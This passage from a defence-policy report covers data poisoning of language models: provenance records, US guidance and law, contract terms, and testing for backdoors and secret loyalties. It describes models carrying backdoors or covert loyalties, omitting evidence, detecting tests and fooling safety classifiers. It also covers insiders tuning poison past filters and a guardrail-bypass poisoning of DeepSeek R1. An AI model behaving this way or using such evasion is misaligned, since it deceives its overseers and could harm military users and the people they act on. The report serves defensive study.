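A ministry could avoid web text and train a model only on documents its own staff had read. This closed corpus would remove outsiders' easiest way to poison the data, but it would be very small. One hundred people reading full time for a year would cover about 4 billion tokens. The table shows how large a model each corpus could support at 20 tokens per parameter.

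| Corpus | Tokens | Parameters supported |
|---|---|---|
| SALUTE's military documents | 107 million | 5 million |
| A year's reading by 100 people | 4 billion | 200 million |
| Kimi K2's corpus | 15.5 trillion | 775 billion |

Training on the same text several times would help somewhat but could not close a gap this large. The smallest model in the 250-document experiment had 600 million parameters, three times as many as 100 readers could support.

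No published test appears to compare a language model trained only on fully read military text with a leading commercial one. Indirect evidence suggests that the military model would be much less capable. In Levine and Feizi's tests on images of animals and vehicles, a single model's accuracy fell from 56% to 23% when it had 50 training images instead of 1,000. When every model first learned from all the images without their labels, the accuracy of the vote with 1,000 slices rose from 45% to 89%. Most of the ability came from this broad first stage, but the guarantee then covered only changes to the labels, not to the images.

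Military developers have made a similar choice. The TRACLM, EdgeRunner 20B and SALUTE teams all trained existing models further on military text. This kept the abilities those models had learned from much larger corpora, along with any poisoning.

Leaving out one subject, as O'Brien and colleagues did, loses much less than leaving out most of the web. A ministry could therefore exclude its riskiest sources with fairly little loss. It could also accept documents from a list of trusted publishers without reading them all, which would give it a much larger corpus than its staff could read. The list would show only that the ministry trusted the publishers, so someone could still have tampered with their documents.

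A small closed model makes the most sense for a narrow job, such as sorting incoming messages into a few categories. The handwritten digits example shows that some tasks need little data. A model that summarises foreign news or writes software needs much wider knowledge, which a corpus small enough for people to read in full is unlikely to provide.

### Tracing a behaviour after discovery

Records can also help after a review has failed. Suppose someone discovers that the barracks kitchen's assistant recommends Larkfield Tea whenever a request mentions a "summer fête". The developer can search the training data for documents that contain both phrases, but only if it saved the corpus. If it finds three, the records show where they came from and when, which may help it find the rest.

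The search is harder if the poisoned documents do not mention the behaviour. *AI Integrity* lists finding the training examples behind a known backdoor as an open problem, although it says this should be easier than finding unknown poison. Investigators can use Liu and Sharma's log to confirm whether a particular passage was in the training data, but they have to suspect the passage first.

The study also describes a case where nobody had to solve this problem. In 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text let users bypass the model's safety guardrails. The researcher then co-wrote an account of the poisoning, which a hostile state would not do.

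Once the developer has found the poisoned documents, it can remove them and train again, and it may be able to restart from a checkpoint saved before the first poisoned document appeared. That helps if the poison arrived late, but if 250 documents were scattered at random, the first would appear on average after only 0.4% of the training. The developer would then have to repeat almost all of the training, which would cost millions of dollars even for a model the size of Olmo 3. If the poison was in a military fine-tuning set, the ministry could cheaply repeat the fine-tuning on the original model.

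The developer would also need to find every other model that had learned from the poisoned one, which it can do only if it recorded which model wrote each synthetic example. Removing most of the poisoned documents may not be enough, as one of Li and colleagues' image tests showed, so the developer has to test for the original behaviour again after retraining.

### Davidson's case for tracking all training data

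Tom Davidson makes the most ambitious case for records in *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which the research organisation Forethought labels a rough research note. Davidson is mainly concerned that future AI systems that are secretly loyal to someone could help that person seize power. Under the preferred defence, Plan A, the AI company prevents anyone from swapping a deployed model for another, audits the finished model, and keeps a tamper-proof record of all the data that went into it. Plan B leaves out the record, and Plan C consists only of the audit.

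Davidson writes that defenders have "a strong advantage" under Plan A and expects Plan B to prove inadequate in the end. The reasoning is partly convincing, because defenders already have the advantage of moving after the attacker, and those who have saved all the data can search it again whenever better tools appear. The record can also guide the audit, because an auditor who finds something odd in the data knows what to test in the model.

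Davidson suspects that leading AI companies are still at Plan C, but thinks it more likely than not that they will reach Plan A before such attacks become catastrophic, because very capable AI could by then speed up the engineering work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* includes a goal of keeping central records of AI development, which would be a step toward Plan A. But a ministry buying a model today cannot tell from this goal how complete that model's records are.

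A complete provenance log would expose an employee who secretly added documents during training, provided the employee could not also alter the log. An employee whose job includes choosing data could still add poisoned documents openly, and the log would list them as approved. The log could be used to identify the culprit only after someone had recognised the documents as poisoned, though the risk of being identified may deter some people.

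An insider who knows how the filters work could also keep revising poisoned text until it passed. Davidson suggests restricting knowledge of the filters to fewer people. *AI Integrity* recommends dividing that knowledge among separate teams, but notes that this slows the work, may produce worse filters, and concentrates power in the few people who understand the whole system. It also suggests planting known malicious examples to check that the filters still catch them. Secrecy also limits what buyers can check. Anthropic removed parts of its public roadmap, partly to avoid informing attackers about its protections, so customers cannot check those parts.

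Provenance records prove less about model-written data, because data with a complete record may still contain poison that no reviewer recognises, as in Draganov and colleagues' attack. Davidson anticipates a related attack, in which someone with access to a half-trained model uses it to create innocent-looking data for the rest of the training. Davidson suggests accepting data created during training only if the company has tracked and vetted its origin.

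The defenders' advantage is therefore strongest against outsiders and undeclared data, and much weaker against poison that a trusted person or model has added to the approved set. No one, including Davidson, has yet tested this advantage in a full contest between attackers and defenders. The note proposes such contests, in which attackers get more access each time they fail.

"All the data" also has to include more than text, because in on-policy distillation the teacher influences the student through probabilities rather than words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, saving every probability at two bytes each would take 200 kilobytes per token of text, or 200 terabytes for a billion tokens. Keeping a hashed copy of the teacher and the student's text would take much less storage and let an auditor recalculate the probabilities.

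## What defence buyers can ask of model suppliers

Suppliers hold almost all the records that could support a claim about training data, and a defence ministry sees them only if a contract or law gives it that right. US law has begun to address this, and several governments have published advice on it. But public debate on military AI has mostly been about what armed forces may do with the models, rather than the data used to train them.

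### Commercial models in military use

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, opened in December 2025 with a government version of Google's Gemini. OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Starshield AI's Grok for Government joined it at the end of August 2026. By late September, more than 2 million people had used the platform in a single week, according to Graham's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026).

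In May 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, agreed with eight companies to run their AI on classified networks. The department's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* lists them as Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. The agreements cover Impact Level 6, for secret data, and Impact Level 7, which Breaking Defense (2026) describes as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

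Anthropic is not one of the eight. The Trump administration blacklisted the company in February 2026 after it refused to loosen limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In late October, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) cited media reports that the military was still struggling to remove Claude from critical systems.

Commercial models can also reach other countries' forces through intermediaries. Palantir owns the Maven Smart System and licenses it to the US military and its allies. The system's tools include language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. An ally whose version includes those models would have a contract with Palantir, so it would have to go through Palantir to ask a developer about training data.

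Little is public about a proprietary model's training data beyond its EU summary. Neither the Pentagon's release on classified networks nor the Department of War's announcement of Grok mentions training data. Grok is accredited to handle controlled unclassified information, but that accreditation concerns how well the system protects what users put into it, so a model with a backdoor could also meet the standard.

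OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* includes a ban on deliberate surveillance of Americans among the agreement's published terms. This ban restricts the buyer's conduct, whereas a term on training data would restrict the supplier's. Any confidential terms may go further.

Hostile text can also reach these systems through web search. When Gemini joined GenAI.mil, the Department of War presented the model's connection to Google Search as a way to ensure reliable answers. The chatbot audits found most of the Russian propaganda in answers from models that could search the web, so a buyer should ask about search separately.

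### The 2025 guidance on data security

The most detailed official advice is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the cyber security centres of Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The advice is voluntary, and its intended readers include defence contractors and the owners of US national security systems.

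The agencies advise anyone who buys a finished model to get assurances from its developer about the data and its sources. They also want the developer to certify that the training data contained no "known compromised data". Because this certificate covers only known compromised data, a supplier that has never searched its corpus could sign it more readily than one that searched hard and found two suspicious documents.

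A second, more useful request is for developers to describe their filters and provide evidence that they work, such as test results. The agencies call filtering "a best-effort endeavor" and do not say which filters to use, because they consider it impractical to prescribe methods for web-scale data while research is still under way.

The advice is most practical for data that the buyer controls. The owner of a dataset signs the original version cryptographically, and anyone who revises it signs the revision. Before each training run, the operators check the dataset's certificate. If the check fails, they stop the run and audit the whole dataset. The procedure applies to fine-tuning and preference data as well as pretraining text, so a ministry could use it to protect a military dataset between the final review and the training run.

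The agencies accept that web-crawled data has no trusted original whose hash a later user could check. They suggest relying on consensus, for example by trusting an image-caption pair only if it appears on many websites. That would hinder someone who controls one or two sites, but it would be less effective against a large group of sites such as the Pravda network. It would also discard a lot of specialised text that appears in only one place.

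The agencies advise adding clean data to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned examples so that the model forgets them, but later research has undermined this advice. Souly and colleagues found that the amount of clean data made little difference to whether the model learned a backdoor. Kwon and colleagues also cite forthcoming work in which diluting the poisoned data strengthened some backdoors. The advice still makes sense for countering general damage to a model's quality, and training on clean examples after the poisoned ones can weaken a backdoor.

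The agencies also suggest how to distinguish an attack from data drift, in which a model's accuracy declines because its inputs no longer resemble its training data. They associate gradual changes with drift and abrupt ones with an attack. A backdoor may not affect performance until its trigger appears, so steady performance is not evidence that a model has no backdoor.

### Requirements in US law

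Congress gave the Pentagon until mid-June 2026 to adopt a department-wide policy on AI security under the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets US defence policy (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, 2025). The policy must cover threats such as model tampering and supply chain attacks. The law's list of threats does not name data poisoning, although a supply chain attack could include it.

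*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Pentagon to write a security framework that covers data poisoning, and then to change its procurement rules so that contractors must follow the framework. The covered technology includes "data used in the development" of a system, so a supplier would struggle to argue that its training corpus was exempt.

Congress required a progress update by mid-June 2026 but set no deadline for the framework or the procurement rules. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a framework by early December. Congress also told the Pentagon to build on existing cybersecurity standards where feasible, but those standards mainly protect information on a contractor's computers from theft and tampering. A crawler can collect a poisoned web page without anyone breaking into a computer, so the Pentagon would need to add rules for that case.

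According to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), another provision, section 6602(d), directs the intelligence agencies' chief information officer to develop template contract terms on rights related to AI datasets. Other buyers could copy the resulting terms. They would help with poisoning if they included a right to inspect the supplier's data, but not if they only settled who owns the data that an agency provides.

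The Institute for Law & AI notes that the act also bans certain foreign AI products, such as DeepSeek. Such a ban is simple to apply and controls who trained the model, but it doesn't control who wrote the web pages that an American model was trained on.

In mid-October 2026, the successor act for fiscal 2027 was still going through Congress. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026).

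A separate Senate bill, from the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand, would require companies with AI contracts worth $100 million or more to tell the Pentagon who has access to their models' weights and training (Vincent, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, 2026). They would also have to report any sabotage of data or models. They would confirm at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate, and report serious incidents, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours of discovery.

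These rules would be most useful against insiders, because they would show who could have altered the data. They would reveal little about poisoned web text, which a supplier can report only after finding it. The supplier would have to report material vulnerabilities and worrying model behaviour within seven days of discovering that the issue was material, so the deadline would depend partly on its own judgement.

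The $100 million threshold could also exempt a small contractor that fine-tunes models on military text. In experiments, fine-tuning was the stage that needed the fewest poisoned examples. A ministry that wants the same reports from smaller suppliers would have to require them in its contracts.

### Contract terms for each kind of data

What a ministry can reasonably demand depends on who is able to examine the data.

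| Data | Who can examine it | What the ministry can require | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military fine-tuning set | The ministry | A full reading, then a signed version | Poison that readers do not recognise |
| Synthetic data from a contractor | The ministry and the contractor | The text, and the name and version of every model that wrote or graded it | Traits that the text passes on without visible signs |
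| The developer's post-training data | The developer, or an auditor with access | Records, audit rights and notice of incidents | Poison that the filters miss |
| Web text for pretraining | The developer, if it kept a copy | Searches of that copy for particular sources or phrases | Whether a few hundred unknown poisoned documents remain |

The ministry has the most control over its own fine-tuning set. If its staff can read the whole set, it has little reason to accept a supplier's summary. The contract should cover everything the contractor uses in that round of training, including general examples, which far outnumbered the military ones in SALUTE.

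For the developer's own data, the most valuable contract term may be one that requires the developer to keep the corpus and its records for as long as the military uses the model, so that they can be searched later. Storing the text is cheap, so cost is a weak reason to refuse.

The ministry could also ask for the right to have the corpus searched. An intelligence service may know of hostile websites that no public blocklist includes, but may not want to give the list to a company. The developer may not want to hand over its corpus. An auditor with a security clearance could run the search on the developer's premises and report only the matches. This would find text from known sources and, if the auditor searched for wording as well as web addresses, copies republished on other sites.

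A buyer could ask what the supplier looked for, instead of asking for a certificate that no known poison remains. A useful answer would identify each filter, the data it covered, the date it ran and its miss rate on test documents the supplier had planted. The buyer could then compare miss rates between suppliers, though only for known kinds of poison.

Developers should have to report an incident once they reasonably suspect one. For example, a developer might learn that someone had tampered with a code repository in its corpus two years earlier. It may not know whether this affected the model, but the ministry would want to know about the tampering before giving that model a more sensitive job. The same duty should apply if the problem lies in another model that wrote some of the training data. If an intermediary such as Palantir supplies the system, its contract with the developer would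 need matching terms.

None of these terms can replace trust for web text gathered years ago, because many of the pages will have changed or disappeared and the developer may have kept only a filtered version. The supplier can still state which parts of the corpus nobody has searched for poison. A ministry could reasonably insist on that statement, since it requires no new technology and is more informative than a general assurance.

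### Testing the finished model

No contract can establish what old web text contains, so the ministry has to look for harmful behaviour in the model itself. Kwon and colleagues advise governments to invest now in methods for evaluating models. To look for secret loyalties, they propose making a prioritised list of principals the model might serve, then testing the model in situations where each one's interests are at stake, with matched controls.

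In the barracks kitchen, a tester could ask the assistant to compare Larkfield with another tea supplier, then swap the two names and ask again. An unbiased model would favour Larkfield in about half of the answers. If a planted preference raised that to 55%, the tester would need about 780 independent comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. If it raised it to 60%, the tester would need about 190.

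A loyalty that appears only under a particular condition takes many more tests to detect. Covering 100 possible principals under 100 conditions would take 7.8 million comparisons. At 1,000 input tokens each, they would cost about $31,000 at Gemini 4 Argon's price, excluding the answers. A ministry could easily afford that, but its list of principals and conditions might still be incomplete. Kwon and colleagues also warn that a model may recognise when it is being tested.

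Tests can also catch problems unrelated to poisoning. Kwon and colleagues note that in July 2025, Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Its developer, xAI, called this unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of its origin. A search for poisoned documents would probably have found nothing, but a test could have exposed the pattern by comparing the model's behaviour on questions where Musk had taken a position with its behaviour on questions where he had not.

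The ministry should test the version of the model it will use, after all fine-tuning and with the search tools and instructions the model will have in service. The agent backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted, for example, worked far more often after fine-tuning on clean data than before.

Kwon and colleagues also recommend that evaluation tools come from a different source than the systems they evaluate. A supplier's own monitoring model could contain the same backdoor as the model it monitors. They cite an experiment by Bowers and colleagues in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety classifier, a model that screens for harmful requests and answers. The classifier's ordinary performance fell so little that adversarial testers could have missed the change.

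### Inspecting the model's internals

Researchers can also examine a model's weights and activations for signs of a planted behaviour. To detect a secret loyalty, Kwon and colleagues suggest checking whether the model treats one person or organisation as having a special influence on its actions, compared with similar ones. They warn that signs of loyalty may be difficult to distinguish from ordinary knowledge. A model trained on the web will know far more about the US president than about a junior minister, without being loyal to either. A narrow loyalty that depends on a trigger may leave even fewer traces.

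Two US research programmes examine finished systems, so they do not depend on the supplier's account of its data. TrojAI, from the intelligence agencies' research organisation IARPA, develops ways to detect backdoors in trained models. SABER, from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, aims to build a team that attacks AI-enabled battlefield systems to assess their security. A detector that works on small research models must still be shown to work on the much larger ones that armed forces buy.

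Inspecting a model requires access to its weights, which a ministry has if it uses an open-weight model. For a proprietary model, the ministry could require the supplier to run tests the ministry chooses, or to let a cleared auditor run them. This may be easier to negotiate than access to the training corpus, because the auditor can report results without copying the weights or any text from the supplier's computers.

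### Limits on authority and a choice of suppliers

A ministry can also limit the harm a poisoned model can do. An agent restricted to a short list of approved commands could not have run the attacker's command in Hu and colleagues' experiments, even if nobody knew about the backdoor. Kwon and colleagues expect robust monitoring to confine a secretly loyal model to subtle, low-stakes actions.

These limits work less well when the model's job is to inform people. An officer who must approve every target still relies on the system's summary of the evidence. If the model leaves out a report that counts against a strike, the officer may approve the strike without noticing anything wrong. For that kind of work, the ministry could require the model to link every claim to its source and have someone else check a sample of the original files for omissions.

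Kwon and colleagues also advise governments to buy AI from several suppliers. The Pentagon already does, and the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* suggests that users can now consult several models. Disagreement between models can alert a user to a planted bias, as long as the models do not share it.

Suppose each of three models has a 2% chance of containing the same bias. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least two models have it is about 0.12%. If the bias comes from web pages that all three developers collected, the probability could be as high as 2%. Using models from different companies therefore protects well against an insider at one of them, but less well against poisoned web text. A buyer could ask suppliers which public datasets and teacher models they have in common.

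### Speed and assurance

The case against strict requirements is that they could leave armed forces with worse AI than their adversaries have. The White House's AI Action Plan states that the United States must "aggressively adopt AI within its Armed Forces" to keep its military lead (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Graham reports that the Pentagon's top AI officer described calls to slow AI development as "unilateral disarmament". In section 1513, Congress also requires the Pentagon to weigh the benefits of any new security requirement against the drawbacks of slowing AI development and deployment.

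This concern is justified for the strictest demands. A ministry that accepted only models whose training text had been read in full would have to do without the leading ones. If it demanded proof that web text contains no poison, it would exclude every supplier that answered honestly, because none could provide that proof. The difficulty of replacing Claude also suggests that losing even one supplier can be disruptive.

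*The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* (2026) argues that rapid adoption gives adversaries more accounts, connections and stored data to attack, and that convenient tools gradually make users less careful. The article is about leaks and careless use rather than training data. Toh and Mullins come closer to the problem of poisoning, arguing that because the military mostly rents its AI, it has little ability to oversee the models and data behind its decisions. They want the government to rebuild its own expertise, even if that is slower and costs more at first.

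Wide deployment also makes a weak backdoor more useful to an attacker. GenAI.mil users had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents by May 2026. Across that many agents, even the weakest backdoor that Hu and colleagues detected could succeed regularly if its trigger were common.

Many of the terms a ministry could ask for would add little delay. Saving the corpus, naming the teacher models and reporting incidents are mostly record-keeping, and reading a small fine-tuning set takes only weeks. Testing takes longer for some uses than others, so the ministry could let staff use a model for travel forms while still testing it for intelligence analysis or targeting.

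A ministry has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract and builds a model into its systems. If it asks for records afterwards and the supplier refuses, its only option may be to remove the model, which the Pentagon has found difficult with Claude.
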